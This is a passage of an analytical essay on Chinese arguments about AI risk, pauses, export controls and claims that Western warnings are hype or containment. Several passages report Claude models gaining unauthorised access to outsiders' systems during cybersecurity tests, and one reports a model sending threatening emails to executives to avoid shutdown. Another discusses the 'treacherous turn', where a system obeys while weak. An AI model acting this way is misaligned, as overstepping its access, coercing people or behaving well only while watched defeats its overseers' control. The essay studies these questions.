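One reply is that a poorer or trailing country rationally accepts more risk. A poor country needs growth more urgently, and Jie's remark that a country expects more security as it develops suggests it expects less beforehand. A trailing country has a reason to gamble. An ice hockey team that is a goal down in the last minute often replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker, because losing by two goals is no worse than losing by one.

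The arithmetic partly supports this. If a strategic loss would do China 150 units of harm instead of 100, the delay would do 6 units of harm and would no longer be worth it. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) also describes Chinese policy cycling between control and growth as leaders' views of the country's technology and economy have changed.

The hockey comparison fails for catastrophic risk, however, because a country that is behind still has nearly everything to lose. The risk also falls on people in other countries, who gain little from China's catching up. And the reply gets weaker as the gap closes.

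A more serious objection is that trailing competitors have the strongest reason to cut corners. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites evidence that Chinese laboratories tend to rush their models out, while OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable ones in-house for months. Quick releases aren't necessarily careless, and leading companies have accidents too. Anthropic, for example, disclosed in September 2026 that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. Still, if the pressure of being behind makes developers less careful, the example's 1% risk of catastrophe is too low for a country in that position.

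### What precaution costs

Precaution sometimes slows development. According to Kanchwala, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both said in late 2026 that their companies had slowed internal work in recent months, and Altman said this had created a real competitive disadvantage. Precaution may slow Chinese companies more in one respect, because they have fewer chips, and a chip can't train the next model while it is running safety tests.

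Other precautions do not seem to slow development much. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, writes that China has built the world's most extensive AI regulations over four years without dramatically slowing innovation. Companies have to register and test their models, and experts from industry, universities and government write the technical standards. This is good evidence that China can regulate and grow at once, but weaker evidence about the most advanced models, because the early rules mainly controlled information, and a rule about what a chatbot may say is very different from an order to stop training.

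At the Hong Kong forum, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, pointed to civil aviation, which innovates constantly under strict safety rules. He wanted the law to require companies to report incidents, which would slow them only a little. Gao's proposal to restrict only systems that might rewrite their own goals would also slow developers only a little, if they could recognise such systems beforehand. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the session, warned that developers might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits set for it. In that case they would have to test many more models, which would slow them more.

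A delay might even hurt a follower less than a leader. ChinaTalk compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another, sheltered from the wind. They can learn from American models' answers, copy methods that have already worked, and buy training materials after the price has fallen. ChinaTalk is discussing an American slowdown, but the comparison also suggests that a Chinese company that waited a few months could recover some of the lost ground cheaply. That advantage would shrink if American companies succeeded in their efforts to stop others from training on their models' output.

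### Who has to stop

The harm a pause would do also depends on who takes part. The pause letter did not ask China to stop alone, and it set a limit that Chinese companies had not reached. If they were two years behind, as Zhou estimated, a six-month pause in America would have cut the gap to about eighteen months. That is consistent with the Future of Life Institute's assurance that six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

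A fairer objection to the letter is that the halt might not have ended after six months. The signatories also wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the risks are manageable, and the institute conceded that the wider reforms it wanted would take longer than six months. If the halt had lasted more than two years, Chinese companies would have reached the ceiling as well.

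Amodei's proposal in 2026 was less favourable to China. He thought democracies should slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead over China, according to a Reuters report that Chen Qingrui cites, and he also wanted tighter chip controls. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told The News International that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies (*Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?*, 2026). Even a pause that slowed both countries equally would keep China just as far behind, whereas a ceiling on the most advanced models would let it catch up.

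The invented figures show why a mutual pause can still be attractive. In the original example, China's safeguards could reduce the whole 1% chance of catastrophe. If half of that chance instead comes from foreign systems, a Chinese delay prevents only 2.5 units of expected harm and adds 4, so China should refuse to stop alone. If the other side stops too, the safeguards again prevent 5 units. The chance of a strategic loss also rises less, perhaps from 10% to 11%, so the pause adds only 1. A government could therefore reject a one-sided pause and accept a mutual one without changing its mind about the danger.

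China's official statements allow for some international cooperation on AI. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, collects several of them, including Beijing's support for discussing an international AI institution at the United Nations. China Daily attacked Amodei's plan but also wrote that China and the United States should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*). Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem (*China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*).

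Verification is a major obstacle to a binding agreement. Sullivan points out that counting algorithms, or working out everything an algorithm can do, is much harder for inspectors than counting missiles. Sheehan thinks a binding agreement is probably impossible for now. He recommends that each country make its own systems safer for its own security, whatever the other does. That advice is compatible with the development-first view as long as the precautions don't slow development much.

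### The same argument in Washington

American opponents of slowing down make the same argument about China. In *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson says he often hears that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but that it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Donald Trump said that whoever wins the AI race "wins".

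American and Chinese fears of falling behind also reinforce each other. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the American fear back to 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Chinese officials now cite the American restrictions as proof that China must develop faster.

The arguments differ in two ways. Americans are defending a lead, so they can't argue that a trailing country should accept more risk. The version Thompson describes starts from the premise that AI could escape human control, so a mutual pause that both sides could verify would answer it. Zhou's 2023 version began by setting that worry aside, and someone who accepts Zhou's argument could still object that an equal pause would keep China in second place.

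Chinese commentators see the weakness of this reasoning when Americans use it. Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, told Global Times that Washington's fear of China catching up was pushing safety and long-term risks aside, and called this a narrow view of AI. His criticism also applies to anyone in Beijing who treats the fear of falling behind as sufficient reason not to slow down.

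## The claim that it is too early to worry

In March 2023, Zhou wrote that it was too early to worry because Chinese companies were two years behind GPT-4. Chinese scientists have given two other reasons that could support the same conclusion. One is that AGI is far off for every country. The other is that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are the wrong approach to AGI, so better chatbots don't bring it much closer.

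These three reasons are independent. Zhou's would no longer apply if China caught up, but a scientist who considers language models a dead end needn't care which country has the best one. None of the three is enough to justify doing nothing, because preparing for a danger takes time, and even a distant danger could arrive before the preparations are finished.

### China is behind

Zhou's argument reasonably assumes that dangerous abilities will appear first in the most advanced models. If they do, a country two years behind has the real advantage of two years' extra notice, during which it can watch what goes wrong elsewhere.

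Whether the lag gives China enough warning depends on how long safeguards take to build. Zhou estimated the lag but not the time needed to build safeguards. Suppose American developers will reach some dangerous ability in three years, and Chinese developers two years later. If China needs four years to prepare, it can wait a year before starting, but if it needs six, it is already a year late.

The lag also shrinks if China's policy works, so people who want China to catch up as fast as possible can't also count on the lag lasting. By October 2026, Zhou himself thought China had nearly caught up.

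A model's danger depends on what it can do, regardless of whether American companies have better ones. Those companies have also advanced, so a Chinese company that was still two years behind them in 2026 would be two years behind something far more capable than GPT-4.

China may also be behind in safety work, which would leave it less time to prepare. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* that Chinese research on AGI safety lagged behind work abroad, and that the country's academics and companies concentrated on developing AI and seldom thought about making AGI safe. Things had improved by 2024, when Sheehan found Chinese university groups working on many of the central technical problems, but he also found that China's leading AI companies published relatively little safety research, unlike their American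 counterparts.

Someone can see China as a follower in AI without reaching Zhou's conclusion. Zhang Linghan, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, called China a "leading follower" at a forum in Shanghai in July 2024. According to Concordia AI (2024), the AI safety organisation that hosted the forum, she argued that Chinese rules therefore had to help the technology develop, but also settle who is legally responsible when it does harm. She wanted regulators to separate immediate risks from uncertain future ones and assess what both require. Her argument favours lighter rules but still allows plenty of preparation for future risks.

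### AGI is far off for everyone

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Gao Wen, the laboratory director who told a Hong Kong forum that development was paramount, described AGI as a distant possibility. Sheehan, who reported the remark, did not say how many years away Gao thought AGI was. He contrasted Gao with two other speakers, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who wanted AI research to shift urgently towards safety.

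Three years earlier, Gao had co-written the 2021 paper on AGI with Liu and five others for a Chinese engineering journal. They expected an AGI to be able to redesign the rules of its own development, perhaps far more efficiently than people could. Each improved version would be better at making the next improvement, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. If this happened without countermeasures, they wrote, the result would inevitably be catastrophic.

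They also explained why people might not see the catastrophe coming. They borrowed the term "treacherous turn" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom for the possibility that a system that obeys people while it is weak will stop once it surpasses them. Good behaviour in early laboratory tests would not show that an AGI would stay reliable later, because it could work out its own strategy from what it knows.

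The paper also makes a version of the claim that it is too early to worry. It says people need not worry about AI harming them while it is weak and they can control it. This fits poorly with the paper's point about testing. If good behaviour in a weak system reveals little about a strong one, people have to do the protective work while AI is still weak, which is when the paper says they needn't worry.

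Gao's two statements are consistent. The 2021 warning was about what would happen if an intelligence explosion came, while the 2024 remark was about when AGI might arrive. The paper also cited Chinese scientists who thought real AI was very far away, or at least decades off, and it concluded that researchers should start preparing anyway.

At the 2024 conference too, Gao seems to have believed both that AGI was distant and that people should prepare for it. According to Concordia AI's summary of his speech, he described the dangers of AGI, from technical flaws to misuse, and proposed preventing them through interpretable models, control over the values built into them, technical standards and international cooperation. All of these are recommendations in the 2021 paper. His position in Hong Kong in 2026 was similar.

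One reason for thinking in 2021 that AGI was far off was that few researchers were trying to build it. Liu and colleagues cited a 2018 article by the computer scientist Zhou Zhihua for the view that mainstream academics were not aiming at AGI and advised against actively pursuing it because it worried them. That had changed by December 2025, when the big Chinese companies were pursuing AGI, as Kulacki noted, even if it wasn't driving Party policy.

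In July 2025 Yao told a reporter that AGI was arriving faster than anticipated, according to Yicai's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*. He added that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms. A mathematician can prove that a sorting program will always put a list in order, but nobody can prove anything comparable about how a large model will behave. Yao had already been warning about AI for years, so his revised forecast is weaker evidence than a sceptic's change of mind would be. Zhou's change between 2023 and 2026 is stronger evidence in that respect.

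Xi Jinping also referred explicitly to "loss of control" (失控) in his speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, as one contributor to a discussion of the speech in DigiChina's *Forum* pointed out. It was his first known reference to that risk in AI specifically, although he had raised it in January at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. The contributor doubted that China's leaders shared the main worry of safety researchers abroad, that a system will pursue aims its makers did not intend. Xi also gave no forecast. Still, his public mention of loss of control makes it harder for officials to say that it is too remote to discuss.

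The larger weakness in the argument that AGI is far away is that a catastrophe may not require AGI. Zhang Yaqin, dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) and a former president of Baidu, evidently wrote the first-person account in an unsigned 2024 text on the institute's website. He put AGI ten or even twenty years away, but described great risks that would come earlier, as AI moves from handling information to running machines and biological systems, where it could get out of control or be used by bad people. He expected the risk to grow exponentially as finance, the military and other decision-makers came to rely on large models.

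Liu and colleagues linked loss of control closely to machine consciousness, which makes loss of control seem remote because nobody knows how to build a conscious machine. Zhou made the same link in 2023 but now calls it a mistake. The break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models support his later view, since people could see that something had gone wrong without settling whether the models were conscious or counted as AGI.

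### Language models are the wrong road

Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, makes this argument by comparing China's achievements in language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Climbing brings a person closer to the moon but will never get him there. Zhu thinks making language models bigger will not produce AGI either, because they have no cognitive architecture and cannot reason causally or mathematically.

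Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected the views of Zhu and about a dozen other Chinese scientists and officials in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, complained that language models use too much data and computing power, lose old skills when trained on new ones, and can't detect their own errors. Li Wu, a neuroscientist at Beijing Normal University, thought that simply adding parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, would not lead to true intelligence.

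Most of the scientists made a weaker claim than Zhu. Tang Jie, who founded the model company Zhipu, thought enlarging models still had a long way to go but would not guarantee AGI on its own. He also believed human-level AI has to be "embodied", meaning that it learns by acting in the world, as a robot does. Zhang Yaqin wanted to combine language models with the laws of physics and structured databases of knowledge. Huang Tiejun, the founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wanted to integrate language models with embodied systems and brain-inspired designs.

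The difference matters for predicting when AGI will arrive. Recent progress is little help with that if language models are a dead end. But if they are one component among several, a large part of what AGI requires is already in place, and the rest could take two years or twenty. The scientists who want to add something to language models have not given a reason to expect a long wait.

They also weren't telling the government to relax. A plan Beijing's city government issued in May 2023 had five items on AGI technology. Four were about large models, and the fifth called for "new paths", including embodied and brain-inspired systems. The city was betting on several routes at once, as investors do when they want a result but don't know which route will work. Hannas and colleagues even thought this variety might help China get to AGI first, a conclusion close to the opposite of "too early to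 worry".

Their evidence shows that doubts about language models are respectable in China, but not how common they are. They searched for papers published since 2021 that dealt with both AGI and language models, found 78, and discarded 15 as off topic. From the remaining 63, they picked 24 as examples of work on the models' shortcomings. This method will find critics whether they are a majority or a small minority. Several of the scientists also have a professional stake in whether the doubts are right. Zhu founded his institute on the premise that language models are a dead end, and Zeng Yi, an AI ethicist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is building a rival system modelled on the brain's neurons.

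The CSET report is also old for this field. It came out in January 2025, when o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, was new, and it treated o1's better results as a patch on a system with no real engine for reasoning. By 2026 companies were selling agents that plan, write software and operate other programs. Zhu may still be right that something essential is missing, but Claude was able to break into somebody else's computers without it.

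### The same people often hold both views

Several of the scientists who doubt language models also worry about catastrophe. Huang Tiejun co-wrote the 2021 paper with Gao. Zhang Yaqin compared the risks of AI to those of nuclear weapons and pandemics. Zeng Yi has said he fears that AGI will surpass people in intelligence, according to *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. Tang's company Zhipu became the first Chinese firm to sign the safety commitments that leading AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, as Sheehan recounts. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, had signed a statement that March on red lines for AI developers.

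A scientist can think that today's method won't lead to AGI and still fear what a better method would produce.

Hannas and colleagues report that Zhu would count a system as AGI only if it could handle an unlimited range of tasks, including ones nobody had defined for it, and set its own tasks. A machine that chooses its own tasks seems harder to control than one that answers questions. Zhu's solution is to have values as well as data drive the system, so that its own values lead it to behave well and it needs fewer external restrictions. He argues that people fear AI because they distrust large models, and that trust depends on shared values.

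Building values into machines is an old idea, and Liu and colleagues had already explained why it is difficult. A machine told to make people smile could make them happy or stimulate the muscles in their faces, and no list of rules can cover every situation. Liu and colleagues thought that reproducing the way people acquire values would work only in a simulation of an entire human brain, which would need extraordinarily precise scanning and computing technology. So if Zhu is right about the path to AGI, China needs a different kind of safety research, and there is no reason to expect that research to take less time.

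Zhu's view does support waiting in one respect, because research on how to interpret or restrain language models could be wasted if AGI has a completely different design. But a registry of powerful systems, a duty to report accidents and a procedure for shutting a system down would be useful whatever the design.

### Doubts about hype, jobs and money

English-language accounts sometimes group all Chinese doubts about AI together. Fu's article on "AI-skepticism" covers wasted investment, exaggerated claims, unemployment and existential risk. Few of the people he quotes were discussing whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

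Mei Hong, a computer scientist at Peking University, complained that people promise too much on the basis of isolated successes and ignore the conditions that made them possible. Sun Weimin, the chief engineer of China's internet regulator, said large models were overhyped and still some way from being useful tools of production. Zhu called the field exciting on the surface and chaotic in substance. These are judgements about how useful the technology is. If Mei is right, some forecasts of AGI are probably too early as well. But he was criticising people who generalise from a few cases, and that would apply equally to anyone who cited a few failures as proof that AI is harmless.

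A disappointing product can also be dangerous. Zhu objects to language models partly because nobody can interpret them and they may leak data. An unreliable model that merely wastes money when it writes bad advertising copy could hurt people if it ran a power grid.

Other critics worried about money. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned that provinces rushing into AI would end up with too much capacity and "a tangle of bad debts". Robin Li, the head of Baidu, thought it a tremendous waste for so many companies to build their own basic models. In July 2025 Xi asked officials whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Wu Xiaoying, an economist at Peking University, saw heavy investment in AI but no matching gain in productivity across the economy.

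People who argue that China must develop AI as fast as possible can't easily cite Tan, Li or Wu in support, even though both groups sound dismissive of predictions of all-powerful machines. Tan and Li's argument implies that China should build fewer data centres and models, and Wu's implies that lagging in AI harms the economy less than Zhou supposed in 2023.

The worry about jobs is different again, because AI can only replace workers if it works. Cai Fang, a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said that China's rapidly installed industrial robots have already displaced workers, and that the benefits of technical progress do not trickle down into employment. Someone who fears mass unemployment from AI expects it to be very capable, which makes other dangers more plausible too.

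Fu does include one clear warning of catastrophe. In June 2025, Yao spoke of "existential risks" from large language models and cited one that, presumably in a laboratory test, sent threatening emails to company executives to try to avoid being shut down.

### What "too early" would have to mean

Zhang Yaqin gives the clearest answer to the claim that it is too early to worry, because he accepts its main premise. He thought AGI was ten or twenty years away, but he wanted research on its risks to start at once. In the text from Tsinghua AIR, he described a common opinion among engineers that they should finish the models and the technology first and let the government regulate afterwards. He called this wrong because he thought it might be too late to regulate the technology once it was finished.

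Preparations need to be finished before the danger arrives, and a forecast of the most likely date is a poor guide to whether they will be. As an invented example, suppose forecasters see a 50% chance of a dangerous system within 15 years and a 12% chance within six, and safeguards take six years to build. A government that aimed to be ready in year 15 would start nine years from now and have a 50% chance of being too late. If it started now, that chance would be 12%. Even people who believe AGI is 15 years away therefore have a good reason to start now, unless doing so has serious drawbacks.

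Some preparations take years, as China's present AI rules did. Zhang wanted developers to register any system above a certain level of ability, including copies and modified versions of open models, which anybody can download. He also wanted governments to set red lines and cooperate on a procedure for shutting down a system and all its copies as soon as it crossed one. These measures would take a long time to organise, especially between countries that don't trust each other.

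A government could safely wait to prepare if tests of each new model could reliably show when danger was near. Chinese institutions had started work on such tests by July 2024, when they described them at the forum that Concordia AI hosted. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, had a benchmark that included red lines for AI. The Shanghai AI Laboratory was building test sets for models that handle both images and text, and studying how several AI systems behave together.

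The experts at the forum agreed that the existing tests were insufficient and improvised, and Qiao Yu of the Shanghai AI Laboratory said that researchers still understood little about the risks of large models. In another session, speakers agreed that existing methods could not ensure that models were safe. Yang Yaodong of Peking University was especially concerned about systems that copy or improve themselves without human help. Tests have surely improved since 2024, but even a good test would miss the danger if a system behaved well only because it was still weak, a problem known as the treacherous turn. A plan to worry later therefore depends on someone developing the tests now.

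"Too early" is much easier to defend as an objection to pausing the training of new models than as an objection to Zhang's other proposal. A country that paused training 15 years before it was necessary would give up a great deal for nothing. Zhang's other proposal was that companies, national foundations and research institutes working on the most advanced models should spend 10% of their investment on studying the risks. If AGI turned out to be twenty years away, they would have spent some money early, but they would still have 90% of it for development.

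## The claim that warnings serve Western companies or hold China back

People who say it is too early to worry about AI can still believe that those who worry are honest. Other Chinese critics question the motives behind the warnings, making three claims that are easy to confuse.

The hype claim is an accusation against companies, and the containment claim is an accusation against states. The two don't always fit together, because a policy that holds China back can hurt a Western company. Nvidia, for example, loses sales when Washington tightens its chip controls. The third and mildest claim is that every country, company and profession describes the risks of AI in the way that suits it best.

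### Every country defines the risk to suit itself

Dong Ting (2025) made a mild version of this claim in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, a China Daily article that Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) republished. In July 2025, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI might soon surpass people and threaten their survival. Scientists and policymakers from rival countries nodded gravely. Dong observed that the world returns to fierce competition after every such conference, and she asked why even survival can't unite humanity if the threat is truly existential.

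Dong answers that countries now compete to define the risk. The blast and radiation of a nuclear weapon can be measured, and climate change has agreed indicators, but AI is "a blank canvas" because nobody can prove whether the greatest danger is unemployment, discrimination, a takeover by superintelligence or something nobody has thought of. Each power therefore defines the risk in terms of its own strengths. The United States stresses existential risk from the most advanced models, which makes its technology companies "both sources of danger and essential partners in control". Europe stresses ethics, where it can draw on its experience of regulating data. China calls AI safety a global public good, which Dong acknowledged also serves to challenge Western dominance.

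She found the same habit in companies and professions. OpenAI talks about aligning AI with human goals, which is a real technical problem and also one of the company's research strengths. Computer scientists warn of technical catastrophe, philosophers of moral hazards and economists of upheaval in the labour market. People normally identify a danger and then design rules for it, but Dong thinks that with AI they choose the story and the rules first and work out the threats afterwards.

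She did not conclude that the threats are imaginary. "Acknowledging construction doesn't mean denying reality," she wrote, and she considered technical research, contingency plans and practical safeguards essential whatever the definition. Groups can disagree about which danger is greatest, and each can seek more funding for its own, even when all the dangers are real.

Dong applies her thesis to China too, which is the best thing about it. For example, in *建构人工智能发展的国际规则* ("Constructing international rules for AI development"), a 2023 report from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, Lu Chuanying and colleagues accused Britain of trying to control the making of AI rules. Later in the report, they advised China to seek the leading role in making those rules.

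Her solution to the puzzle is less convincing. Climate change has the measurable indicators she says AI lacks, and governments still struggle to cooperate on it because each wants the others to bear the cost. Countries could fail to cooperate on AI for the same reason, even if they all agreed on the danger.

Dong also doubted that the world needs one comprehensive agreement. She proposed "competitive governance laboratories", in which governments test different systems of rules in practice and learn from one another. This is a sensible approach to problems like biased hiring software, since a country whose rules fail can copy a better set, but it works badly for loss of control over AI, where one country's failure could harm everyone and leave no chance to learn from it.

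### The comparison with nuclear weapons

In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting past the trap of the nuclear analogy"), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), who teach international affairs at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, objected to the most common comparison for AI, nuclear technology. Their examples included Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI scientist, who wanted to limit the spread of advanced AI much as governments limit nuclear technology, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, who in July 2023 called for an international AI agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy.

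Su and Jia's first objection is that AI spreads more easily than nuclear technology. Nuclear technology came out of secret, tightly controlled laboratories and has limited uses, while AI has grown through openly shared code, and people discover its uses by adopting it widely. Su and Jia considered AI closer to solar power than to the nuclear bomb.

AI risks also differ in kind from nuclear ones. A nuclear regulator knows what the danger is but may not know where it is, such as which state is hiding enriched uranium. Su and Jia call this a problem of unequal information. With AI, they argue, regulators and developers are equally ignorant, because neither can say in advance what will go wrong or where. The nuclear powers also knew they wanted to prevent the spread of the bomb, so they could work together on that while competing with each other, but there is no similar agreement on what to prevent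 with AI.

They concluded from this that the comparison does harm. It makes AI look like a weapon, which encourages secrecy and discourages open research. It makes relations between China and the United States look like the Cold War, although the two economies depend on each other, unlike those of the United States and the Soviet Union. It also reminds countries of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which restricted latecomers. A government that expects similar rules for AI has a reason to race ahead before anyone writes them.

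Su and Jia gave two explanations for why people draw the comparison anyway. Some believe it, and it comes naturally to the many scholars of AI and security who spent years studying nuclear weapons. Others use it because it helps their cause. Su and Jia put American hawks in this second group, saying they promote Cold War comparisons to win support at home for a harder line on China. This is a version of the containment claim, but Su and Jia direct it at hawks rather than at scientists such as Bengio.

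Their evidence for what goes wrong is the export rule that the United States announced in January 2025. By their account, it cut China, Russia and North Korea off from advanced chips, cloud computing and the weights of closed models (the numbers that make a trained model work). They saw it as the old method of arms control by opposing blocs, and expected it to fail because a blockade pushes its target to make its own substitutes. They cited DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download, as an example of how little a blockade can achieve.

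Much of this is persuasive as criticism of copying nuclear institutions, but weaker as a reason to be less afraid. Su and Jia want experts to calm the public, and cite research which found that people's worry about AI came from what experts had told them, not from actual disasters. But if neither regulators nor developers know what could go wrong, they can't know that the fears are excessive.

The authors also suggest that controls should apply to the components that allow AI to spread, not to the finished product. Advanced chips are the most obvious of these components, and Washington restricts them. Training the largest models takes thousands of these chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town, so that part of AI is less like solar power than Su and Jia suggest.

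### Who makes the hype claim

The clearest example of a named Chinese executive calling the warnings hype is Zhou Hongyi's October 2026 conversation with TMTPost, although he thought the danger itself was real. Dong made a similar point when she described technology companies as both sources of danger and partners in controlling it, but she was explaining how the American framework works, not accusing anyone of dishonesty.

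The claim is at least as common in the West. In 2023 Andrew Ng, who had opposed the pause letter, told an Australian newspaper that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source models, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" (TechNewsWorld). He thought lobbyists were using this fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers.

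Ng's mechanism is plausible. If every developer of a powerful model had to pay for the same expensive audit, a company with billions in revenue could easily afford it, but a small rival might give up. Rules that made developers responsible for every copy of their models would be even harder on those who let anyone download them, as many Chinese companies do.

Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the effects of automated decisions, proposed a different mechanism in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He argued that AI companies flood the debate with possible future dangers. Most twentieth-century industries that faced evidence of harm from their products instead spread doubt by asking for more research. The heads of several American cigarette companies chose this approach in December 1953, when they met at the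 Plaza Hotel in New York, worried that scientific findings would lead the government to curb smoking.

His comparison also makes the strategy look odd, because AI companies tell customers and governments that their product might be unsafe, while the cigarette companies wanted people to think theirs was safe. Such warnings invite the regulation that the cigarette companies were trying to avoid. The warnings could still benefit AI companies if they drew attention away from present harms, or if the companies expected to help write the rules.

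### Chips, rules and closed circles

The containment claim has more evidence behind it, because some Americans say openly that they want China to stay behind. In January 2025 DeepSeek came close to the performance of leading American models at lower cost, at least in some respects. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged this, but wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that it made American controls on chip exports "even more existentially important". He also wrote that companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail", a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

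The essay damaged Amodei's reputation in China. GenAI Assembling's *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?* reports that Anthropic had a considerable following among Chinese researchers and developers, many of whom announced overnight that they had lost their basic respect for the company and for Amodei. The article notes that Amodei presents himself as an idealist who wants to build the safest AI, and calls his essay in effect a "declaration of war".

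Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* collected reactions from chat groups of Chinese AI engineers, product managers and investors. Many thought Amodei wasn't entirely wrong but had left out inconvenient facts. One engineer listed four American executives who wanted restrictions on China's AI industry and concluded that the argument was no longer about technology but "about politics, about picking sides". Another, in a long rebuttal that circulated widely, accepted that the controls might delay some Chinese breakthroughs but thought capital markets, supply chains and home-grown hardware would defeat them in the long run. Like Su and Jia, he denied that AI resembles nuclear weapons. The speakers are anonymous, and the rebuttal is about whether controls work, not whether advanced AI is dangerous.

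Named scholars have made the containment claim about international rules. In October 2023, a few weeks before Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety, Lu and colleagues argued that Britain claimed to seek a common approach to AI risk, but that its prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had accidentally revealed the real aim, to secure British and American "joint leadership" in future technologies. They wrote that Britain also hoped to control the debate over the rules by putting an international AI regulator in London.

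The summit fits this reading only partly. Britain invited China, and China signed the closing statement, the Bletchley Declaration. Sunak may well have wanted to lead, but the invitation suggests he did not want to write the rules without China. Lu and colleagues described AI's safety risks as a challenge that humanity has to face together, not as a pretext. They complained that rich countries were deciding how to face it.

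China's exclusion from other bodies gives the claim firmer support. Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi (2023), in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* ("Trends and new developments in the global security governance of AI"), accused the United States and Europe of using non-binding rules to build "small circles" that shut China out. Their main example was the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada proposed through the G7 group of rich democracies. The White House objected at first, partly because it feared that over-cautious rules would hold back the technology. The United States joined after the French digital minister, Cédric O, argued that Western countries needed common rules if they didn't want to adopt a Chinese model in which AI controls the population.

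This is good evidence that Western governments have used AI rules to compete with China, but poor evidence that they used warnings of catastrophe to do it. The French minister was concerned about surveillance, and the American government resisted the partnership because it disliked caution. Zhu and Su dated their report 23 March 2023, before the press had covered the pause letter, and they were writing mainly about weapons. So Chinese suspicion of Western AI rules began before the public argument over loss of control, and the newer warnings reached people who already had reasons to distrust their sources.

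During a summit on military AI in The Hague in February 2023, an American defence official told a reporter that China and Russia had not publicly explained how they make sure their military systems are safe. In the same report, Zhu and Su called this a smear. The statement did serve American interests, but the official's motives don't determine whether China had published such procedures.

### Fu Ying in Paris

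Fu Ying makes a different criticism, which also concerns American efforts to restrict China. She is a former vice foreign minister and ambassador to Britain, and she founded the Tsinghua center that later republished Dong's article. On 10 February 2025, she sat beside Bengio on a panel about the science of AI safety at an event held around the AI Action Summit in Paris.

According to Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit*, she thanked Bengio for leading the international safety report, then called it "very, very long" and admitted that she hadn't finished it. The Chinese translation ran to more than 400 pages. BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* reports that she defended open-source models, which outsiders can inspect for faults, and said that the American giants' lack of transparency "makes people nervous". Bengio replied that criminals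 could misuse open models, though he conceded that it was easier to find problems in DeepSeek's assistant than in ChatGPT.

Someone also asked Fu Ying why China had no AI safety institute like those in other countries. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), she answered that China had an equivalent in a network of institutions set up with government support. She stressed China's part in the British summit and its scientists' close contact with foreign colleagues, and did not present China as a victim of exclusion on this point.

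Fu Ying's main complaint was that persistent American efforts to block China's technology were "poisoning the atmosphere for cooperation", a phrase she repeated in an article later that month. In Fu Ying (2025), *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, she named two levels of concern in China about AI safety, the risks of present applications and those of future AI, and proposed geopolitical interference as a third. She also recalled telling Henry Kissinger in Beijing in 2019 that if countries stay at odds and use advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand".

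The containment claim is that safety is an excuse for restricting China. Fu Ying argued that restricting China makes AI less safe, which assumes that the danger is real. She also described leading Chinese scientists as "broadly aligned" with their foreign peers on AI safety, so she is unlikely to have thought that those peers were inventing the danger.

None of these named critics says that Westerners made up the danger of AI to stop China. The closest claim is the "Star Wars 2.0" theory, which Zhou attributed to unnamed people in China and rejected as one-sided.

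### What a speaker's interest can prove

Suppose the hype claim is right about motives, and American companies gain from every frightening headline about AI. Some made-up numbers show how much this would matter.

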